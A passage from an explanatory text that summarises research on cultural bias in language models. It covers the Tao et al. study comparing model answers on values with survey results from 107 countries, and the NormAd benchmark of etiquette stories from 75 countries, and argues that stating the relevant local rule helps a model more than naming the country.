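Naming a culture in the prompt helps, but not reliably. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to questions about values with survey results from 107 countries and territories. Without a nationality in the prompt, the answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking GPT-4 and its successors to answer as a person from a given country brought them closer to that country's results in 71 to 81 percent of cases. The study measured values, and a model that reproduces a country's views on religion could still be wrong about routines, such as when people there eat lunch.

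Models judge etiquette better when the prompt states the rule than when it only names the country. Abhinav Rao, Akhila Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NormAd*, wrote short stories based on the etiquette of 75 countries and asked models whether the behaviour in each was acceptable. Given only the country or a general value, the models scored below 60 percent, while people scored above 90. When the prompt included the relevant rule, the best models scored close to 85 percent and people above 95. Naming the country doesn't help a model that doesn't know the custom. If a robot is collecting medicine in Tehran, a sentence from a local pharmacist about what to do when the money is declined would probably help it more than the word "Iran" in its prompt.
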